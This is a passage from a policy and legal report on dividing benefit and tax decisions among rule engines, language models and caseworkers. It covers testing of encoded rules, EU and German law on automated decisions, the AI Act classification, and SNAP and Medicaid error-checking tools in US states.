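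Software can also generate the missing cases. Han and colleagues point to CUTECat, a tool for Catala that uses concolic execution. It runs the program on one case, records the conditions that determined the path, and solves for values that would lead down a different path. For the household scheme, it could start from an income of 2,360 and work out that 2,400 leads to a refusal. Someone who knows the law must still judge whether that refusal is right. Metamorphic testing needs no known answer because it compares related cases. For example, a family that earns 100 more should never receive a larger benefit. This check would expose a formula that adds 30% of income instead of subtracting it, but it would miss a wrong comparison sign at 2,400.

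A second encoding by someone who hasn't seen the first would probably reveal it. If the two programs differ only at 2,400, a prover can find that value even if no one thought to test it. The team then checks the law to decide which program is wrong, since the error may be in the trusted one, as it was with the widowed taxpayers. A second model can produce another encoding with little effort, but it may misread an unclear sentence in the same way as the first.

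A language model's review of rule changes is a useful addition to static checks, which examine rules without running them, especially when the reasons for the changes are on record. In a pilot by Handschuh and colleagues, a small open model read proposed rule changes together with the reasons for them. When one changed decision contradicted the stated reason, the model noticed in 29 of 30 reviews, and it raised only one false alarm in 30 reviews of sound changes. However, the contradictions were plain and the changes were short. In a separate study, models reviewing sets of 64 rules found a missing rule in only 3 of 10 cases. Static checks found every structural fault that the researchers had planted, without using a model.

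None of the automatic checks would have stopped Robodebt. If two teams follow a specification that divides annual income by 12, their programs will produce the same results for every input. The regression cases will also pass if someone calculated the expected results by the same method.

### When the law has two readings

Sometimes a lawyer and a programmer can compare the code with the law and still not know whether the code is right. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) gives an example from the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky, involving the US tax exclusion for selling one's home. A husband has lived in his house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and a year later they sell because her workplace has changed. She has lived there for only half of the required two years. In such cases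 the statute reduces the dollar limit for single people or the one for couples, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't make clear which one applies. On one reading the couple may exclude up to $500,000 of gain, while on the other they may exclude only $375,000, because each spouse has a separate limit, $250,000 for him and $125,000 for her.

Lawsky encoded both readings and had the solver Z3 search for facts on which they disagree. Catala instead requires a programmer to state which rule takes priority before the program can run. Yadamsuren and colleagues encoded the two readings in Prolog with help from GPT-5, and their program also reported the conflict, but only because the researchers already knew both readings. If a team sees only one reading, it will encode that one and the program will run without any warning.

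Here the tax authority has settled the question with a regulation that adds the separate limits together. An agency that encodes an unsettled rule needs a similar decision from someone with the authority to interpret the law, because otherwise the programmer's guess becomes the agency's policy. The agency should also record the decision next to the code, so that a person who loses money because of it can challenge the interpretation.

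### Judgement as a fixed test

An open-textured term such as "temporarily absent" has no fixed set of readings to choose from, so applying it takes judgement. A caseworker makes that judgement as long as the engine prompts them to say whether the term applies. But an agency that wants to decide cases automatically will be tempted to replace the prompt with a test the engine can calculate, such as "away for less than 12 months".

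Under that test, a son in the second year of a degree who comes home every weekend no longer counts, and his parents lose 192 a month. A son with an 11-month contract and his own flat does count. The test is easy to apply and treats everyone with the same dates alike, but it also removes the caseworker's power to notice that the dates are misleading.

There are serious arguments for removing that power. Two nurses may give the same person different numbers of hours, and a person whose family is persistent may get more hours than someone whose family is not. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid evidently shared this concern in Arkansas. It told the state, in an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" and that nurses' discretion could not determine the hours.

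However, a formula treats people consistently only on the facts it includes. Brown and colleagues point out that such tools can assess a person by the average needs of people with the same diagnosis, and can prevent an agency from asking follow-up questions. For example, an assessor told Tammy Dobbs, another Arkansan with cerebral palsy, that her daily care would fall from eight hours to about four. The assessor could see Dobbs's situation but had no way to act on it, and according to a report in the AI Incident Database, she apologised and said that this was what the computer showed. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reports that a similar algorithm has cut funding for almost 900 people in Nebraska and that Ohio and Indiana are introducing it.

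An agency can try to keep both the formula and the judgement by letting a person override the result. Idaho did this with a tool that set care budgets for people with disabilities. Managers could raise a budget if someone needed more for their "health and safety", but nobody had defined the phrase. Brown and colleagues describe large cuts followed by long and difficult appeals, and more than 4,000 people became part of a class action. The tool was based on a small, unrepresentative dataset. The state did not update it every year as planned and had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. The override reintroduced an open-textured term, but only for people who had already lost money and could argue for an exception.

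## Who has decided in the eyes of the law?

Idaho's managers could override the software's care budgets, so formally a person made the final decision. But a manager who approves nearly every figure may be deciding very little. Similarly, a caseworker may sign the refusal of the household's application after a rule engine has calculated the result from a fact that a language model supplied. The family's rights to an explanation, a human review or an appeal can depend on which of these steps the law treats as the decision.

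### A credit score that counted as a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private company that scores people's creditworthiness. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

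Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include producing a credit score, even though someone else refuses the loan. The credit agency SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the Court found that it played a determining role because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

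The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not do so because it generally doesn't have the details. The ruling also makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The safeguards must include at least a chance for the person to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result.

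Some commentators question the Court's reasoning. Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it unclear whether a score is a decision at all, and notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report the objection that whether a person took part in a decision is a fairly objective question, while the strength of a score's influence is uncertain and may be hard to prove. A loan applicant, for example, cannot see how often a bank departs from the scores it buys.

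### From a score to an extracted fact

If the engine sends the household a refusal with no person involved, the refusal is an automated decision on any reading of the law, even without the SCHUFA judgment. The judgment matters more when a caseworker signs the final decision or when a different organisation runs the model.

Suppose a contractor's model reads the family's papers and reports "temporarily absent: no" to the agency. If the family's income is 2,360, the engine will then refuse every time. A bank can ignore a low score, but an engine always applies its rules to the facts it has accepted, so it draws on the model's answer even more strongly than the banks drew on SCHUFA's scores. Similarly, if the model labels a file "incomplete" during triage and the engine then closes it automatically, the label has settled the outcome.

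The counter-argument is that extracting a fact is not evaluating a person. The GDPR's recital on Article 22 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects", and SCHUFA predicted how people would behave. A model that copies the figure 1,180 from a payslip does neither. If every automatic step that affects an outcome were a decision, a scanner that misread a digit would be making decisions too. The concern about a gap is also weaker when one agency runs both the model and the engine, because that agency has everything it needs to explain the outcome.

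This argument is strong for copied amounts but much weaker for "temporarily absent", because the model has to judge the son's circumstances. It is weakest for a label such as "likely to be overpaid", which is a prediction about the family and hardly differs from a credit score. The ruling concerns only scores, so extending it to extracted facts is an inference.

An agency can at least measure how much influence a model's answer has. It could rerun last year's files with the opposite answer and count how many results change.

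### Explaining a result when a model supplied the facts

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the scoring company sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

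The Court held that a person in her position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to tell which of their data the software used. The Court suggested that an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

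By that standard, a rule engine's raw trace would probably fail, because it is a detailed description of every step. But it is an excellent source for a suitable explanation. Take the refusal that resulted from misreading "twice a month" as "every two weeks". The agency could write:

> We calculated your monthly income as 2,556.67 because we recorded that your employer pays you 1,180 every two weeks. The limit for three people is 2,400. If your employer pays you twice a month, your income is 2,360 and you would receive 192 a month.

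The agency can find the last sentence by changing one fact and running the engine again.

The trace doesn't show where "every two weeks" came from, although reading the payslip was part of the procedure that the agency actually applied. The explanation should say that software read the frequency from the payslip, and quote the line. The parents have a separate right under the GDPR to see their data and check that it is correct, which matters more here than any account of how the model works internally.

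A judgement is harder to explain. If the trace contains only "temporarily absent: no", the agency still has to explain why the term didn't apply. Asking the model for the reason is risky, given the false derivations that Wang and colleagues found. If the trace instead contained separate findings, such as "has a two-year lease" and "comes home once a month", and a published rule or a caseworker drew the conclusion, the parents would have something they could dispute.

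A supplier may object that the details are a trade secret. The Court has ruled that the company must then give the contested information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule.

### Germany's limits on full automation

The GDPR lets national laws authorise automated decisions, and Germany has used this option cautiously. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedures Act (reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to reclaim an overpayment.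 A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a condition is met, and courts review such judgments only to a limited extent.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as examples of the few procedures that qualify for full automation. The broadcasting rule, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, permits automated notices but repeats the condition about discretion and assessment.

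The two conditions don't exclude every decision that calls for judgement. German courts fully review how authorities apply many vague terms, and the authority then has no margin of assessment, because in law there is only one right answer. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give "prevailing public interest" as an example. The authority is bound in its decision, yet algorithms can't apply the term. The history of section 35a doesn't support the scholars who would therefore read it as excluding such terms too. If "temporarily absent" were a German term under full court review, section 35a might let software apply it, even though two careful caseworkers could disagree about the son.

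Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and for social benefits, and the household's benefit would fall under the social code. Both codes allow full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Under the social code, the agency must also consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would not pick up. A taxpayer can request individual treatment in a special section of the return, and confidential risk criteria and random checks send further returns to officials.

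These rules make the model's sorting legally important. If the parents write that their son comes home every weekend, the letter may give an official a reason to take over. When a model decides whether a letter contains such a reason, it also decides whether the engine was allowed to issue the result.

An automated act that breaches section 35a is usually unlawful but not void, so it stands until someone challenges it. A court may treat the breach as a mere procedural error. If the decision required discretion, however, the act also has a substantive flaw and may be void.

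German law puts far fewer restrictions on software that only assists an official. An agency can therefore avoid section 35a by having a caseworker sign each result, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may then stop using their discretion and adopt whatever the software recommends. Bavaria's 2022 digital law instead drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions, but requires regular checks of the algorithms and an easy way to reach a person.

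### Is reading a payslip merely preparatory?

The EU's AI Act classifies software by its purpose. It places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a provider can avoid this classification if its system poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises these as performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of a completed human activity, detecting patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or preparing for an assessment.

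Reading payslips seems to count as a narrow procedural task. Freshfields, another law firm, lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task, and a model does this when it fills in the engine's fields.

But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would remove the exemption for most couplings of the kind described here. The Commission assesses split architectures as a whole, to prevent providers from avoiding the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. A preparatory part stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case". The Commission gives the examination of an application for public benefits as an example. A model that sorts incoming mail into payslips and letters might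 still be exempt, but one that passes the wage to the rule engine probably would not be.

A provider could reply that the guidelines cover several AI systems working together, whereas a rule engine may not be an AI system. A recital to the Act excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. On that view, the only AI component reads documents, and ordinary software assesses eligibility. This reading is reasonable, but it would encourage providers to split systems in the way the Commission wants to prevent, and a cautious agency shouldn't rely on it. The guidelines are a consultation draft, so the final version could settle the point either way.

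The European Commission says that a provider can't escape the classification merely by requiring human involvement, such as a caseworker's. It treats that involvement as evidence of what the system's task is.

The exemption is also unavailable if the system profiles people. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that an Annex III system that does so is always high-risk. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, location or movements. Copying a wage is hard to describe as an evaluation, but concluding from a lease and some train tickets that a son is no longer "temporarily absent" comes much closer to one.

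Agencies have more time than they expected to resolve these questions. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Leaseurope says the rules for AI embedded in products, which can include medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so the SCHUFA judgment already applies.

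### When does a person's involvement count?

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The EU starts from a prohibition, whereas the UK generally allows automated decisions as long as the person is told about them and can comment on them, contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. If the household's file contains a medical certificate and the model uses it, those limits could apply even if the decision looks like a simple income calculation.

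"Meaningful" is an open-textured term. A caseworker who has the payslip, the time to read it and the power to change the result is clearly involved in a meaningful way, while one who clicks "approve" on forty files an hour probably is not, whatever the job description says. Many real arrangements lie in between, and it helps to ask which step the person checks. A caseworker who reviews only the engine's calculation checks the part least likely to be wrong. A colleague who corrects "every two weeks" to "twice a month" before the engine runs changes the result from a refusal to 192, and has a good claim to meaningful involvement even without seeing the final figure.

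Some American rules avoid this question by specifying who must decide, such as a public employee for certain benefits or a clinician for certain insurance denials. These rules only work if that person does more than sign the decision.

### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian case raises the opposite problem, because a computer produced what looked like a decision and a court found that nobody had made one. In 2014, the tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000. The letter said this included an estimate of the interest he owed. An officer had entered details into a template system, which generated the text. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest, saying that nobody had decided to waive it.

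In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was the outward act, but the officer had not reached the conclusion it seemed to express. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with automated systems, and that an authority should not be able to disown such a letter because of what an official had or hadn't thought.

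The ruling has awkward consequences when a model writes the letters. Suppose the engine calculates 192, but the model writes a letter granting 291, and the parents rely on it to sign a lease. Under the majority's reasoning, the agency could say that nobody decided on 291. The reasoning could also harm people whom an engine refuses without human involvement. If a decision requires a mental process, the refusal may not count as a decision, and in some proceedings only a decision can be challenged.

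Legislation can remove most of this uncertainty. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act, for example, treats a decision by an approved computer program as a decision of the responsible official. Such a provision lets people challenge the engine's refusal, but doesn't by itself determine what happens when the letter and the engine's record disagree. An agency that lets a model write letters should state in advance whether the letter or the record is binding, and what it will do for someone who relied on the other.

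### What the records need to contain

These tests look at different things, including a score's influence, an official's discretion, a system's purpose and a person's involvement. An agency can't apply any of them to a past case if its file contains only the documents and the result. For the household's mistaken refusal, a usable record might look like this:

| Entry | Who or what supplied it | Who could have changed it before the letter | What the family can dispute |
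|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of 1,180 | Model, from a quoted line of the payslip | Parents when confirming the facts, or the caseworker | The amount |
| 26 payments a year | Model, from its reading of the pay frequency | Parents when confirming the facts, or the caseworker | The frequency |
| Son temporarily absent: yes | Model's suggestion, confirmed by the caseworker | Caseworker | Whether the term applies |
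| Limit of 2,400 for three people | Encoded rule, with its version and legal source | Rules team, but not the caseworker | Whether the rule matches the law |
| Refusal | Engine | Caseworker, by correcting a fact or stopping the letter | The decision as a whole |

The third column should reflect what people could really do. If the caseworker's screen didn't show the payslip, the record shouldn't list the caseworker as someone who could have corrected the frequency. It also helps to log which documents a caseworker opened and how often caseworkers change what the model reports. A low rate of changes may mean that caseworkers approve everything or that the model is usually right. An agency can find out which by having someone else reread a sample of the files the caseworkers left unchanged.

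The last column determines whether an appeal can succeed. If the parents appeal and the tribunal receives only the engine's inputs, rerunning the calculation with 26 payments will produce the same refusal. The parents need to be able to dispute the number of payments, and the tribunal needs the payslip to see that they are right.

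## How do tax and benefits agencies divide the work?

German tax offices let a rule engine decide cases that do not call for an official. The taxpayer enters income and deductions in the fields of a return, and the software calculates the tax and issues the assessment. The taxpayer has already read the documents and decided which field each amount belongs in, so the system does not need a language model, and any reading errors are the taxpayer's.

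American taxpayers work out their own tax before filing, often with a program such as TurboTax, which runs a calculation engine on their answers to its questions. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and its competitor H&R Block have added chat assistants based on language models. These assistants have no formal authority, since the engine calculates the figures and the taxpayer signs the return. But a parent who asks one whether a student son counts as a dependant will probably enter its answer. In the tax experiments with hand-written rules, the model passed its facts directly to the engine, whereas here the user enters them. A guarantee that the program calculates correctly would not cover a wrong answer from the assistant about the son.

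Tax authorities answer questions of this kind too. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service evaluated its telephone help lines, to which it gradually added machine assistance. The help lines inform taxpayers but don't assess their tax. The paper uses them to show that a large agency with limited resources can test such a service, and contrasts the IRS with US states, which have introduced benefits chatbots with very little evaluation.

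States are now also using software to check individual benefit cases before they pay, mainly because errors are about to become expensive.

### What a payment error costs a state

The federal government has so far paid for all benefits under SNAP, the US food benefit, while states decide who qualifies and share the administrative costs. Every month, states re-examine a sample of case files, and federal reviewers recheck about half of them. The sample totals 50,000 files a year across all states, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*, a news report on the latest results. The payment error rate, which is the percentage of benefit money that states overpaid or underpaid, was 10.62% nationally in fiscal 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026).

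Most of these errors are honest mistakes. The State of Michigan (2025) gives the examples of a caseworker who uses the wrong payslip or miscalculates a household's expenses, and a participant who forgets to report a change in income. Using the wrong payslip is the kind of reading error that turned the invented household's 192 into 270.

A July 2025 tax and spending law requires states to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027 if their error rates are too high. This could affect dozens of states (ABC News, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, 2026).

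| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| Over 10% | 15% |

States can choose their 2025 or 2026 rate for the first year. The worst performers get more time to pay. A state whose 2025 rate was at least 13.34%, such as Alaska with over 23%, doesn't have to pay until fiscal 2029 at the earliest.

The scale has steps, so a small change in the error rate can greatly change what a state pays. Michigan's rate rose to 9.89% in fiscal 2025, and McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, puts the possible cost to the state at $300 million a year. If that is a 10% share, Michigan's benefits come to about $3 billion. A rise of 0.11 percentage points, to 10%, would then cost the state another $150 million, and getting below 8% would save it the same amount. Michigan is spending $37.5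 million to reduce errors, a quarter of either amount.

The rate also leaves out families that the state wrongly refused, because the sample covers only participating households. Suppose a caseworker can't tell whether the invented household's son is "temporarily absent". If the caseworker awards 192 and the son turns out not to qualify, the full 192 counts as an error, whereas a wrongful refusal costs the family 192 a month and doesn't change the rate. Underpayments do count, so a state gains nothing by paying 150 instead of 192. States therefore have an incentive to refuse doubtful cases altogether, as the ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) argues. The federal government measures wrongful refusals separately, but the new cost-sharing doesn't depend on that measure.

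### What the checking tools do

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) uses AI and rule-based indicators to check cases for errors and inconsistencies before the state approves them, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. A caseworker then deals with whatever it flags. In terms of the earlier couplings, MiCARA is a second reader whose findings can delay a case but can't formally refuse it.

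It is unclear whether that second reader is a language model. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI. That platform supports both generative models and other kinds of machine learning. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool helps employees go through cases line by line, which sounds like a language model. The department has said only that it uses no "public-facing" generative AI to process cases. A separate tool reads payslips using optical character recognition, which converts images of text into characters, and enters the data for staff to verify. The department has used such tools for several years.

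Nevada's tool is easier to classify because it does predictive scoring, and nothing in the published descriptions requires a language model. The state spent about $1 million on SAS Payment Integrity for Food Assistance, which analyses the whole SNAP caseload and gives potential errors a risk score so that workers can start with the most likely ones. West Virginia bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning with the same aim.

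Many states also use "bots", programs that carry out fixed steps in an existing system. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists several. These are much closer to rule engines than to language models, although some take more consequential steps.

| Tool | Kind of software | What it does | What is left to a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, MiCARA | AI of an undisclosed kind, with rule-based indicators | Flags possible errors before approval | The eligibility decision |
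| Michigan, document reader | Character recognition | Enters data from payslips | Verifying the data |
| Nevada and West Virginia, SAS | Predictive scoring | Ranks cases by risk of error | Reviewing the case and deciding |
| Georgia, renewal bot | Fixed rules | Fills in the renewal and flags mismatches | Reviewing the case and renewing it |
| Illinois and New Mexico, report bots | Fixed rules | Process reports in which nothing has changed | Incomplete reports and changes |
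| Texas, death-record bot | Fixed rules | Sends an adverse notice if a person living alone matches a death record | Nothing before the notice goes out |

In all of these states, an older eligibility system calculates the benefit, and the new tools work on its inputs or check its results.

Few results have been published. Knezek said in March 2026 that MiCARA had completed 17,500 reviews in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes the "more than $150,000 worth of potential payment errors" to about 1,500 of these, or about $100 per review. If the tool found nothing in the other 16,000, the average across all reviews is below $9. At that pace the state would find about $600,000 of potential errors a year, or about $7 million if each would otherwise have recurred every month for a year. To lower its payment error rate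 from 9.89% to below 6%, Michigan needs to prevent nearly $120 million of errors a year. The tool was new and had covered only a small part of the caseload, so these figures are a poor guide to what it could eventually find. They also count potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often a flag is wrong.

SAS reports that its product helped Nevada caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. If the state would otherwise have kept making those payments, the product would pay for itself in about eight months. The figure covers only overpayments, so it doesn't show whether the tool finds families who receive too little. SAS markets the product as a response to states' "looming budget crisis", and a tool that a state buys for that reason could easily be tuned to find only overpayments.

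### What only a public employee may decide

Officials in all three states say that their tools assist caseworkers and don't replace them, and they have a legal reason to keep it that way. Since 1977, federal law has required states to use merit staff to certify SNAP applicants. Merit staff are public employees whom the state hires and promotes for their ability and protects from political pressure. Under the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), certification includes interviewing applicants, determining eligibility and benefit levels, and making case changes that may affect either.

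The rule lets contractors' employees scan a payslip but not enter data into any field that could affect the benefit. They may run a data match, but only to leave a note or an alert that a merit worker must follow up with the household. A Georgia bot may fill in a renewal as long as a merit worker reviews it. In the household's case, a bot could type "every two weeks" into the frequency field, but a contractor's clerk could not. The family's protection would then depend on how carefully the merit worker checked the bot's entry.

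It is uncertain how much software may do on its own. A study for the USDA Food and Nutrition Service concluded that bots may "stage the case" but can't authorise, deny or change benefits, because a worker must make the final decision in every case. The agency has described the law in similar terms, but Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't contain the words "final decision". The agency has also accepted several bots that finish a case without a worker. When a bot in Illinois processes a report with no changes, the household stays on the programme. A bot in Texas goes further by notifying people that their benefits are ending. It acts only on a perfect match with death records, but a mistaken death record would also produce a perfect match.

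US guidance on unemployment insurance both restricts and permits automated decisions. A 2021 letter from the Department of Labor requires merit staff to analyze the facts behind a determination and to make the determination themselves, and it forbids automated findings of fraud or overpayment. A 2012 handbook from the same department accepts that some states decide certain issues automatically from a claimant's answers, provided the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Germany's statutory limits on full automation rest on a similar idea. The handbook's test doesn't cover whether the claimant's answers are correct.

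In practice, the approval procedure for new tools may matter more than the staffing rule. A state only has to notify the Food and Nutrition Service of a bot like Georgia's. It needs approval in advance for machine learning, and for any software that flags case records for more review than usual. The request must explain how the tool will affect access to the programme, how the state will monitor its accuracy, and how someone could audit the tool's individual actions for an appeal. The stated reason is that such technology "may introduce bias or errors into eligibility determinations". The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, asked the state in July 2026 for any such request concerning its case reader, or for the reasoning if the state hadn't made one. (The federal memo is guidance and doesn't have the force of law.)

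The staffing rule may be loosening. In a May 2026 memo, *Merit Personnel and Waivers*, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service announced that it was reviewing the requirement and invited states to apply for trials in which other personnel certify applicants. The agency had said in another memo that general staffing flexibility doesn't override SNAP's own rule. The trials don't concern software, but if a contractor's employee certified cases that another contractor's tool had flagged, the assurance that a public employee decides would mean little.

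### What a flagged family has to do

A flag is not formally a decision, because the caseworker can dismiss it. Suppose the example household has applied and the engine has correctly calculated 192. A checking tool then compares the payslip with the tax office's record for last year, when the father worked some overtime and earned 28,900, or 2,408 a month. The limit for three people is 2,400, so the tool flags the case as a possible overpayment.

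The caseworker could conclude from the payslips that the overtime has ended and approve the benefit. A caseworker who isn't sure will more likely write to the family and ask for three more payslips and a statement from the employer. The parents then have to receive the letter, understand what would satisfy the agency, and get the statement from an employer who may be slow to provide it. If they have a question, they also have to reach someone at the agency. Santa Cruz (2026) reports in *More Than 770,000 Children Are No Longer Receiving SNAP Benefits* that the share of Massachusetts applicants who couldn't reach a worker on the state's phone line rose from 61% to nearly 81%. If the parents miss the deadline, the agency can refuse the benefit because documents are missing, much as the Danish agency often rejects students who don't reply.

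The file records only that the parents didn't supply a document. A tribunal will see that as a lawful reason for refusing, although nobody at the agency has found that the family earns too much. The refusal may look like a success for the tool, which flagged a possible overpayment that the state then didn't make. The payment error rate won't include the mistake either, since the family never joins the programme.

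Delay alone causes some of this harm. States must normally deliver SNAP benefits within 30 days, but in 2023 twenty states did so less than 80% of the time, and Alaska only 39% of the time. If a review adds three weeks, the family has to buy food without the money during that time, even if the agency pays the arrears later. Some families will give up, and those with the least time and the poorest English are likely to do so first.

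The number of families who go through this needlessly depends on how often the flags are wrong. If 1,000 of 10,000 files contain a payment error, a tool that flags 80% of the faulty files and 10% of the sound ones will flag 800 faulty files and 900 sound ones, so more than half of the flagged families will have files with no error. If the same tool looked for fraud, and 100 of the 10,000 files were fraudulent, it would flag 80 of these and 990 others. The difference matters because Knezek described MiCARA's targets both as the cases most likely to contain a payment error and as those "most likely for fraud". States Newsroom quotes the law professor Michele Gilman making the same point about low fraud rates.

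From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency treated discrepancies flagged by a system called MiDAS as fraud. MiDAS had no language model and, like Robodebt, averaged people's income instead of looking at individual pay periods. People it flagged had ten days to respond and could get a human to look at their case only by appealing. The agency accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93% of them. With MiCARA, by contrast, a caseworker sees the flag before anything goes to the applicant.

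Flags can also help families. If a misread payslip has led the engine to award 546 instead of 192, a check before the first payment spares the household a later debt. A flag can also be harmless if the caseworker settles it by rereading the payslip, without contacting the family. That depends partly on what the caseworker can see. A caseworker who reads "The tax record includes overtime from last year" knows where to look. If the flag shows only a risk score of 0.83, the easiest response is to ask the family for everything again. The ACLU of Michigan has asked whether caseworkers there see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

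States also make many mistakes without such tools. Ho and colleagues cite federal figures for 2023 showing that states handled nearly half of all SNAP refusals improperly or without adequate notice. A tool that reviewed refusals as carefully as Michigan's reviews approvals could do a lot of good, but no state has a financial reason to buy one.

The evidence doesn't show how many people have lost benefits because of a flag. SNAP participation fell by nearly 5 million people in the year to March 2026, but Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) attributes the decline to new work rules, stricter eligibility checks and administrative backlogs. The Massachusetts phone figures have no reported connection with AI. Nevada says its tool has not led to wrongful refusals or delays. A state could test such a claim by hiding a random tenth of the flags from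 its caseworkers for a few months, then comparing how many eligible families in each group received the right benefit on time. The drawback is that some overpayments in the hidden group would go uncorrected.

### Medicaid and the reading of exemptions

The same spending law creates a much larger reading task in Medicaid. Adults who became eligible under the Affordable Care Act must now work, take part in another qualifying activity, or prove that they are exempt. States must also check eligibility at least twice a year. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* reports that 44 state programmes face these checks by January 2027, and that by September 2026 six agencies had committed to AI tools and 21 more were considering them.

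The article summarises a proposal by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy to divide the work by how much judgement each task needs. Ordinary software can use reliable data to look up whether a county's unemployment rate exempts its residents, or whether someone is enrolled in Medicare Part B. Language models would extract facts from payslips and doctors' handwritten notes. People would make the harder judgements, above all about "medical frailty", an exemption for serious or complex conditions that "significantly impair" a person's ability to work or volunteer.

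A single document can involve both the second task and the third. A model can report that a doctor wrote "cannot stand for more than twenty minutes". Whether this significantly impairs the person's ability to work depends on which jobs are considered, and a model given a field called "medically frail: yes/no" is being asked to judge that as well. Mello and Nagireddy propose that the model flag uncertain cases for human review, but this would miss cases in which the model is confident and wrong.

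The most useful part of the proposal is letting the software approve people automatically. A worker whose payslip clearly meets the requirement would keep their insurance without sending anything further, and staff would have more time for the other cases. Wrong approvals don't leave anyone without treatment, but they cost the state money and risk federal enforcement for keeping ineligible people enrolled. Mello and Nagireddy expect that states will have to choose whether to minimise wrong approvals or wrong denials. States could easily end up using a vendor's default setting without making that choice themselves.

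Most states have little time to examine such settings. Thirty plan to stay with their existing vendors, including sixteen that use a company whose faulty earlier Medicaid eligibility software led to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. Even if a tool can only approve people, those it doesn't approve will have to send documents, meet deadlines and try to get through on the phone. People whose medical frailty makes this difficult are more likely than most to go unapproved, because frailty is the exemption the software is least able to confirm.

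## How is the work divided in clinical decision support?

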